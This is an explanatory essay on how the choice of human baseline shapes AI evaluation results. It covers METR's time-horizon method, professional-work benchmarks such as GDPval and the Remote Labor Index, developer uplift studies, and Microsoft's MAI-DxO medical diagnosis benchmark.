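An AI's time horizon gets longer when people appear slower at the tasks. If METR had used the arithmetic mean in the example above, the task would have counted as 70 minutes long instead of 60, because one slow person raises an arithmetic mean more than a geometric mean. Across the whole suite, using the arithmetic mean would lengthen average times by about 25%. Either choice is easy to defend, and the case for METR's is that completion times vary by multiples.

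The treatment of failures matters a little more. The fourth person in the example worked for three hours without finishing, which suggests that the task can take longer than three hours. Counting that attempt as 180 minutes, the least time this person would have needed to finish, raises the geometric mean from 60 to 79 minutes. METR leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that taking failures into account lengthens AI horizons by 28% to 47%.

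The choice of baseliners can matter more than either. If METR's whole pool were faster or slower than the right comparison group by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. For Claude Opus 4.5, which METR gave a horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours) in January 2026, the right figure would then be 2.3 or 12.3 hours. By contrast, letting the human times vary at random widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, because random errors on many tasks largely cancel.

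Random errors don't cancel out completely, though. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated by chance, so an AI that solves them gets too much credit. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the 50% horizons of the strongest models should be about 30% shorter, but anything from no reduction to 60% was plausible. In a simpler test, every task longer than eight hours was counted as exactly eight. Recent horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't explain them.

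The difference is larger between contractors and the people who maintain the software. In METR's original paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve a handful of issues in METR's own code. The maintainers already knew where to look and what the fix had to be compatible with. On issues like these, a two-hour horizon measured in contractors' time would be about 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time.

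| Change to the human side | Effect on the AI's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic instead of geometric mean | about 25% longer |
| Failed attempts counted | 28% to 47% longer |
| Noise in the human times removed | perhaps 30% shorter for the strongest models |
| Tasks capped at eight hours | 10% to 15% shorter for recent models |
| Whole pool off by the typical spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |
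| Maintainers instead of contractors | 5 to 18 times shorter, on one small set of issues |

The first four changes are disputes about arithmetic, and they partly offset one another. The last is a choice about what the AI would replace. A company that hires freelancers for isolated jobs can reasonably use the contractors' times, but one that wants AI to do its engineers' daily work needs the engineers' times. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of such an engineer's work.

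### Comparing reliability with reliability

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, then requires a 50% success rate from the AI at every length. The human baseliners often did worse than that. A curve fitted to their successes and failures gives a success rate of about 22% on the longest tasks in the suite and, when extrapolated to month-long tasks, about 3%. GPT-5 already had longer horizons than the baseliners at both 50% and 80% reliability. To judge whether an AI is as good as these people, one could therefore find the task length up to which it is more reliable than they are.

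To answer that, one fits METR's formula to the humans as well and finds where the two curves cross. At that point the logits are equal:

α_AI − β_AI log₂(t) = α_human − β_human log₂(t)

Solving for the task length gives

log₂(t) = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

The difference between the slopes is in the denominator of an exponent of two, so the answer grows extremely fast and without limit as the slopes approach each other. Suppose the humans have α = 2.6 and β = 0.4, which gives them a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes. The AI keeps its α of 4.2 from the earlier example while its slope changes.

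| AI slope β | AI's 50% horizon | Length at which people become more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.1 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 0.50 | 5.6 hours | 46 days |
| 0.45 | 10.8 hours | about 8,200 years |

METR's measure grows about fivefold from the top row to the bottom, while the crossing point moves from an afternoon's work to longer than recorded history. At a slope of 0.40, the curves never cross, and the AI is more reliable at every task length.

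The same extreme growth appeared in real data. GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, released a few months later, the calculation gives 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The number is so large because the two fitted curves had become almost parallel, so that the model was ahead of these baseliners over the whole range of task lengths METR had tested. It shouldn't be read as a forecast of what the model could do.

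A modest change in the assumed human success rates reverses the impression. METR regards its baseliners' success rates as weak evidence of what people can do, because the baseliners didn't have strong enough incentives to persist. If better motivated people were about twice as reliable on the longest tasks, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes. Similarly, raising the human success rate on a 16-hour task in the table from 20% to 50% cuts the bottom row from 8,200 years to about six hours.

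The fitting procedure matters almost as much. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation made the AI curves slightly too shallow, and correcting it shortened recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. In the example, steepening the AI's slope from 0.45 to 0.47 shortens its 50% horizon by 24% and lowers the crossing point from 8,200 years to 14 years.

Defenders of the crossing point can reasonably reply that a 50% standard is arbitrary, and that it seems odd to deny that an AI is at human level on month-long tasks because it fails half of them if people would fail nearly all of them. The stronger hypothetical baseline also moved the projected date at which AI overtakes people at every task length only from early to late 2026. But that projection relies on an accelerating growth curve fitted to few models, and it extends the human curve far past any task that a person attempted. The comparison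 would be much more useful with well-paid baseliners who had reason to keep going. With the existing baseliners, it mainly shows that the AI had caught up with a particular group of contractors working under particular incentives.

### Why the trend is sturdier than any single horizon

METR's researchers have long said that the rate of growth matters more to them than any model's exact horizon, and the formula shows why the rate is easier to measure. Suppose every human time in the suite is too long by a factor k. Correcting the error shifts each AI's curve by the same distance on the logarithmic scale, which divides every horizon by k. The ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same, so the *doubling time*, the number of months in which horizons double, doesn't change. Using maintainers' times instead of contractors' wouldn't change it either, provided that maintainers are faster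 by the same factor at every task length.

Errors that grow with task length affect the trend, but the effect is small when the tasks span a wide range of lengths. METR's original tasks spanned a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If METR had overstated the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, one of those doublings would be spurious, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer than the measured one. This is consistent with ErnestScribbler's results, in which the doubling time moved by less than 10% across all of the blogger's variations in the human times.

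Recent growth is easier to get wrong because going from one hour to 16 hours takes only four doublings. The same twofold error would mean the true doubling time is a third longer than estimated. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no measured times. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which the public data can't rule out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they would have been for everyone else, and AI progress would have been faster than the chart shows.

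Changing the tasks has had a larger effect on the recent trend than changing the human times. When METR moved to version 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. The strongest models depend heavily on a few tasks: Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours becomes 7 hours 11 minutes if one leaves out the tasks that METR has made public, chiefly because the model did very well on a handful of machine learning problems. (Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.)

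METR found that time horizons also grew exponentially in domains other than software, but their lengths can differ greatly. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A claim such as "AI can do 12-hour tasks" should therefore specify the kind of work.

### Does an extra doubling always mean the same thing?

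METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in log₂ of human time with a single flexible curve for all the systems that could only rise, and let individual tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests. Their model predicted results better than METR's did on tasks left out of the fitting data.

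Their curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 4. A slight improvement in an AI can therefore raise its horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

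This makes the middle of METR's chart harder to interpret. In version 1.1, GPT-4 has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has one of about an hour, so a good part of the progress between them fell in the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian object to treating equal steps on the chart as equal gains in ability, though they don't dispute that measured horizons grew exponentially. Their objection applies much less to recent models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes.

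METR's curve also fits very short tasks poorly. It approaches 100% success as tasks become very easy, but AI systems sometimes fail trivial tasks, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by as much as 100%.

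A well-established past trend doesn't show how growth will continue. The post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the version 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts diverge sharply. As an example of the consequences, METR cites a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project in which one assumption about how fast growth speeds up can move the arrival of the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

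### Longer tasks, and tasks without a marking program

By May 2026 METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and its original chart ended that month with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) replaced it on 20 November with results from an enlarged suite. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

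METR still measures the difficulty of long tasks in human time, but increasingly relies on experts to estimate that time, because timing people would be very expensive. Four attempts at a task that takes 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would require up to 640 hours of labour. At $100 an hour, roughly what GPQA's specialists earned, that is $64,000. People also fail long tasks more often, so each usable time requires more attempts. At a success rate of 22%, getting three successful times for a single task would take about 14 attempts on average and could cost over $200,000. Recruitment is also difficult now that some professionals will no longer work without AI, as the next section discusses.

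Estimates of human working time are far cheaper than measurements, and a trend over many doublings can remain clear despite considerable error in them. They are less suitable for deciding whether a model has passed a fixed number of hours, which matters if a developer has tied a safeguard to that threshold. A fourfold error in the estimate is equivalent to two doublings, or nearly nine months of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for models since 2023.

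The open-ended tasks raise another problem because no program can mark them. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can clear the bar without being useful, so readers' impressions of progress depend on which standard they see quoted. In another task, AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

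Human working time is a less useful measure on tasks like these than it was in the original method. METR can still ask how long a person needs to design a good evaluation, but experts now have to judge whether the AI succeeded, and they may disagree or change their standards as they see better work. Matt Putz, a co-author of the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that the models fell short.

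METR had already found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked the output. In the week of the update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such company data that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do at work. According to Naam, horizons inferred from METR's trend at 80% reliability are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for comparable models, and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough because the long horizons were extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR, and because the companies' tasks may include some that nobody could complete.

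The choice of human baseline could also explain part of the gap. If the companies based task lengths on the working time of their own staff, who know the code, the difference in working time between contractors and maintainers might account for a factor of 5 to 18. That would leave a factor of roughly two to eight to be explained by messier tasks, stricter judges and errors in the extrapolation.

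## Paid professional work: accountants, GDPval and freelance projects

Many professionals produce spreadsheets, reports and designs, which a program usually can't grade. To judge whether an AI does this work as well, evaluators either test professionals alongside the AI or compare its output with work that professionals already finished. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, went through three such evaluations. It scored well above a group of accountants in one, lost most comparisons with experienced professionals in another, and failed about 98% of freelance projects in the third.

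### Twelve accountants and a perfect score

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and test AI models, gave 12 accountants and a range of models the same four exercises. Barton (2026) reports in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that the accountants, working without AI, scored about 37% on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts.

All 12 were licensed in the US as certified public accountants. They averaged about five and a half years of experience, which Barton describes as junior. Each exercise simulated a month-end close, in which accountants settle a company's books for the month. The participants searched the company's files for the right figures, did the calculations and delivered a table, which Mercor scored against a list of criteria. Their scores ranged from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, while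 Claude finished each of its attempts in under ten minutes.

The AI beat the average accountant, the best accountant and the best single attempt, so it comes out ahead however one summarizes the human scores. Twelve people are too few to estimate the average precisely, but the AI would still be ahead if the true average were 70% instead of 37%.

The date at which AI overtook people depends on the baseline. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025. Before the study, the task writers guessed that a junior accountant would score 30% and a mid-level accountant 55%. With 55% as the baseline, AI overtook people by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored about 69%.

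The task authors expected low scores because they had originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, and had kept adding requirements that were realistic but easy to overlook. The requirements also built on one another, so a single missed number could ruin most of the table. If a final figure depends on ten such details and an accountant has a 90% chance of catching each one, all ten will be right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A careful person can therefore get a very low score on a task where a system that almost never overlooks a detail gets a nearly perfect one.

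The exercises suited AI in other ways. Barton writes that the exercises tested what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions. The accountants had no colleagues to consult and no history with the company, and they didn't have to talk to clients or work out which questions to ask. One task author concluded that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results."

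Mercor had also simplified the exercises for the study. The originals come from a benchmark that Mercor built with Ramp, which makes AI software for accountants. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) presented the benchmark in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. The full set has 100 tasks, and the highest AI score on it is 71.5%, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. The perfect score therefore applies to medium-length, well-defined tasks and doesn't extend to the longer version of the same work.

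Barton puts the cost at $0.21 for each criterion Claude met and $10.35 for each the accountants met, or 49 times as much. Much of that gap comes from the accountants' mistakes. If they had met every criterion in the same time, their cost per criterion would have been roughly $3.80 (37% of $10.35), or 18 times Claude's. Neither ratio includes the cost of having someone check the AI's table.

Mercor has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and its business depends on AI developers wanting expert-made tasks. Barton argues that benchmarks should increasingly measure work that was impossible or too expensive for people. This change would increase demand for Mercor's services, since some of its tasks already take many experts tens of hours to build. However, Barton also says that the study doesn't show accountants to be replaceable,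 and even doubling the human average would raise it only to about 74%, well below Claude's score.

### GDPval: blind comparison of finished work

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, compares AI output with work by much more experienced people (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in fields including law, nursing, journalism and property. OpenAI required its experts to have at least four years of experience and accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. The experts averaged 14 years.

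Each expert wrote tasks based on real work and supplied the finished product for each, such as a slide deck or legal memo. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average, and the writer revised it in response. The human baseline is therefore a professional's answer to their own request. The experts reported spending an average of 404 minutes, or nearly seven hours, per task on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public.

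OpenAI recruited other professionals from the same occupation to compare the human and AI versions. These graders saw the request and the background files, and ranked the unlabelled products. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human version 47.6% of the time. The test included no model newer than 2025, and OpenAI's models had been improving roughly linearly on the benchmark, so today's models should score considerably higher.

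A score of 47.6% is slightly further from parity than it looks, because ties count as wins for the AI. If graders called one comparison in ten a tie, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score 55%.

The graders also often disagreed. Two experts judging the same piece of AI work agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie. If ties are ignored, two graders choosing at random would agree about 50% of the time on a model that wins about half its comparisons, so 71% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so it was probably lower for the strongest models. The comparison also wasn't fully blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

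GPT-5's work was often usable even when it lost to the professional's. OpenAI asked other experts to rate a sample of the losing products. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" (about 3% were catastrophic), and in another 23% the second expert thought the AI's version was better. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so if these ratings are typical, about 18% of all its work was unfit for use (29% of the 61% that lost). A manager who wanted work as good as an experienced professional's would have accepted about two products in five, while one who only needed usable work would have accepted about four in five.

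### Freelance projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar standard but uses larger and more varied projects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought samples of past work from freelancers, most of whom they found through the Upwork marketplace. These freelancers had on average worked 2,341 hours and completed 89 jobs there. The final 240 projects include animation, product design, architecture, games, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

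An AI receives the written brief and the input files, and has to deliver the whole project. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether it passes. The AI passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. If the freelancer's version has minor flaws, evaluators are supposed to forgive similar flaws in the AI's. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that the AI passes.

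In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, a commercial system, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Some failures were obvious, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Over a third of the AI products were incomplete, and almost a fifth had corrupted files.

The rate has risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Both had better supporting software than the agents in the original test. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and roughly 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

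Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in the original test, compared with 71% in GDPval. The higher rate is weak evidence that the low scores were right, because two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would have agreed 95% of the time. The team's own checks are better evidence. They rechecked every product that had passed, and two team members re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects without finding any that evaluators had wrongly failed.

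This evidence is less useful for judging recent scores. At a pass rate of 41.3%, chance agreement would be only 52%, so an agreement rate measured today would be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work improved, because the remaining flaws would be harder to spot. In 2025, an evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, compared with over an hour in GDPval.

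### Why the same model gets three different scores

GPT-5's results come from the same period, so progress in AI can't explain the differences between them. (The evaluators did run the model with different tools.)

| | Mercor's accounting study | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human side | 12 accountants tested without AI | Task writer's finished work | Freelancer's finished work |
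| Human working time | Mostly 30 minutes to 3 hours | Median 5 hours | Median 11.5 hours |
| Judge | List of criteria | Professional in the same occupation | Evaluators taking a client's view |
| GPT-5's score | about 69% | 39% | 1.7% |
| Best score given above | 100% (Claude Opus 5) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Part of the difference comes from what each percentage measures. Mercor gives partial credit, so a model that meets 69% of the criteria scores 69%, even if none of its tables is good enough to use. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index judge each piece of work as a whole, so one missing file in a long project can outweigh everything the AI did well.

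The organisers also chose tasks for different reasons. OpenAI started with the industries that contribute most to the US economy and picked well-paid occupations that people do mainly on computers. The Remote Labor Index started with a freelance marketplace and left out most content writing, partly because AI could already do much of it. Including those jobs would have raised AI's scores in 2025. The index's remaining projects often required the AI to check moving images, sound or three-dimensional models, which GPT-5 did poorly. In GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

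The choice of human baseline also has a large effect on the results. Mercor measured what accountants could do in a single sitting, whereas the other two evaluations used finished work as the reference. If the Remote Labor Index's evaluators compared the accountants' tables with the correct solution, few if any would pass, because no accountant produced a fully correct table. Licensed professionals would then have an automation rate near zero.

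For the same reason, Fable 5.2's 41.3% doesn't mean that it is 41% as good as a freelancer. The original freelancer scores 100% by definition. A second freelancer working from the same brief would sometimes do worse work and score below 100%, but the index doesn't measure this. At the prices the original freelancers reported, having someone redo the whole set would cost about $144,000. The result would be a real human baseline, and the AI's score could look much better against it.

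The context provided in a test can favour either the AI or the human experts. GDPval's prompts explain the task thoroughly, while professionals at work often have to figure out what a client or manager wants. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Mercor's accountants had to work without the knowledge of a company that they would normally have built up over months, which is much less of a disadvantage for an AI that never had that knowledge.

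People who have to use the work may apply stricter standards than those in a checklist. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for employees. One of the six, Fable 5.2, had matched or beaten freelancers on 41.3% of their projects. An employer deciding whether to hand over a whole job should give more weight to tests like Epoch AI's, preferably on its own work. For a separate, well-specified task that someone can check, GDPval or even Mercor's study is a closer guide.

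### Developers who won't work without AI

All three evaluations compare AI with people who worked without it, or probably did in most cases. Such people are becoming harder to find, at least in software, as METR discovered when it tried to repeat an experiment on *uplift*, the change in what people achieve when they are given an AI system.

In the original experiment, from February to June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

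METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten returning developers were now 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the true benefit was probably larger.

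The main problem was that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

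Holding back tasks can greatly change the measured saving. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer had two tasks like that and eight others that take 5 hours either way, all ten would take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer submitted only the other eight, the measured saving would be zero.

METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour contributed to the problem. Time had also become difficult to measure because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, or ran several agents at once. If an agent takes two hours on a task and the developer spends ten minutes on it, either number could reasonably count as the task's length.

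Even accurate task times wouldn't capture the whole benefit of AI. Some developers said they now chose different kinds of task because AI was good at them. In May 2026, METR proposed distinguishing uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work, because the three can differ widely. It also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR has reasons to doubt that the effect is this large, and it had already found that developers' estimates of their speed could be quite unreliable.

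Some professionals will still work without AI. Mercor found 12 accountants who would do so on fixed exercises lasting a few hours. METR struggled to get people to work unaided on their own projects, where giving up AI would mean losing time they cared about. It is therefore considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks, which would stop participants from holding back the tasks that benefit most from AI. But a fixed task may be unlike the work people would choose for themselves.

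Asking habitual AI users to work without AI raises another problem, because they may have lost some of their skill. The section on cancer screening covers this possibility.

### A person with AI as the baseline

METR's next pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had no group working without AI. Participants all tried to speed up the same program, which *fine-tunes* an AI model (gives an already trained model further training). METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active human work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

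This design avoids the recruitment problem because everyone gets an AI, but it can't measure how much faster people are with AI than without it. People with Fable 5 would be about 3.6 times as fast as unaided people if Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 gave no benefit. The result also comes from one task, and speed on a program that a computer can time may be a poor guide to other research.

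Mercor originally designed its study to measure uplift, or how much AI helps accountants, but the models scored 100% by themselves, so a person working with one couldn't score any higher. On such tasks, a person could contribute only by checking the result or by doing parts of the job that the test left out.

GDPval's data show how checking limits the benefit. Suppose a professional asks an AI for a piece of work, reviews it, and redoes it from scratch if it isn't as good as a professional's. The expected time is

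T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the AI's working time, R is the review time, w is the AI's win rate and H is the time a person needs to do the task. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109, w was 0.39 and H was 404. That gives 360 minutes, so the professional would be only 1.12 times as fast, although GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a person. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, the professional would have been slower than without AI. Even an AI that always won would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast, unless reviewing became quicker.

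Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the calculation is biased against AI in some ways, because it leaves out the time someone would normally spend reviewing a human's work. It also leaves out the cost of rare but disastrous mistakes, which would favour keeping the review.

A company choosing between AI alone and its present staff should compare AI with the staff as they work now, which often means with AI. An unaided baseline would overstate the AI's value to that company, since the staff already get some of the benefit. An unaided baseline is still better for tracking AI progress over several years, because the performance of people using AI changes as the AI improves. People with Fable 5 did in 4.4 hours what took eight hours with a model released less than a year earlier, so a baseline measured with the older model would already be badly out of date. Older human work, such as the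 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, avoids that problem, though most of the projects with known dates are from the past five years and some of the freelancers may already have used AI.

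## Medical diagnosis: doctors tested without their usual help

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced that a Microsoft AI system had diagnosed difficult cases correctly more than four times as often as a group of experienced physicians. Like Mercor's accountants, the physicians worked without AI. They also had no access to textbooks, search engines or colleagues, which doctors would normally consult about a puzzling patient. Microsoft has since tested doctors who could look things up. They did much better, but the AI still got more than twice as many cases right.

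### Published cases, one step at a time

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which Microsoft calls SDBench. It uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The participant, a doctor or an AI, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the case file and reveals a finding only when the participant asks for it. Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a doctor's visit, and test prices come from a large US health system's price list.

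Another language model scores each answer from 1 to 5 against the published diagnosis. A score of 4 or more counts as correct and means that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Microsoft's own doctors checked 112 of these verdicts and disagreed with five. They thought four of the five were too strict, so lenient marking can't explain the results.

Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached a wrong diagnosis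 at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, o3 asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

The human baseline came from 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists in the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked only on the 56 most recent cases, most of which the journal had published after the AI models' training data ended. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes and $2,963 per case and got 19.9% right; the best doctor got 41%. On the same 56 cases, the standard version of MAI-DxO got 83.9%. Across all 304 cases, its accuracy ranged from about 80% to 85.5%, depending mainly on how much it could spend.

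### Why Microsoft took the references away

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The cases are published online, so a doctor could have found the answers by searching. Search engines also show AI-generated summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure what the doctors could do themselves. They acknowledged that doctors normally look things up, consult colleagues and refer difficult patients to specialists, and they called their human score a first approximation.

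Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) pointed out in *AI vs doctors* that these restrictions removed core resources of modern medical practice. They also objected that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. The small number matters less here than usual, because even the best of the 21 scored less than half as much as the AI.

The ban on references is a more serious problem. The AI couldn't search either, but a language model loses little in a closed-book test because it has learned from a great deal of medical literature in training. Microsoft also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible during the study, which gave them a reason to move on when a case was hard.

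The scoring put generalists at a further disadvantage. A primary care physician who suspects an unusual cancer is supposed to refer the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests and makes the diagnosis. SDBench gave no credit for a good referral. An answer that named the right general category of disease but the wrong cause or part of the body scored 3, which counted as a failure, even though it might have been enough to send the patient to the right specialist.

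### With textbooks and the internet

Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The doctors were again primary care physicians and general internists working alone. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), they got 22% of the hard cases right without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO got 83%. The doctors' score without references had barely changed since 2025, so most of the change in the human baseline came from allowing references. If any doctors found the published cases while searching, their 36% would be too high and the AI's true lead would be larger.

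AI's lead over the doctors also doesn't depend much on Microsoft's panel. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% with a simple prompt, at about $8,400 per case, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026). Adding the panel cut the cost by about $3,000 and raised accuracy by just over four points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model, scored 46.4% without the panel, ten points above the doctors who could use references.

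SDBench now also includes more typical cases from emergency departments. On these, the doctors scored 47% and MAI-DxO scored 80%. The panel added almost nothing to what GPT-5 achieved alone.

| Cases | Human baseline | Human score | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard published cases (2025) | Generalists without references | 19.9% | 83.9% |
| Hard published cases (2026) | Generalists without references | 22% | 83% |
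| Hard published cases (2026) | Generalists with references | 36% | 83% |
| Emergency department cases (2026) | Individual physicians | 47% | 80% |

### How much more help would doctors need?

Textbooks and the internet raised the doctors' rate of correct diagnoses from 22% to 36%, doubling their odds of being right from 0.28 to 0.56. The AI was right 83% of the time, which is odds of 4.9, almost nine times the doctors' odds with those references. To catch up, the doctors would need about three more kinds of help, each of which doubled their odds again.

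Referral to specialists might close the gap with the AI. The generalists missed 64% of the cases and scored 47 percentage points lower than the AI, so specialists who took over the missed cases would have to solve 73% of them (47/64) to match it. The new data in *Science* can't show whether they would, because Microsoft tested no specialists or teams.

Colleagues could also help. If four generalists each had a 36% chance of being right and their errors were independent, at least one would be right 83% of the time (1 − 0.64⁴), as often as the AI. Real generalists would often miss the same cases, though, and would have to agree on one answer, so they would do worse, perhaps much worse.

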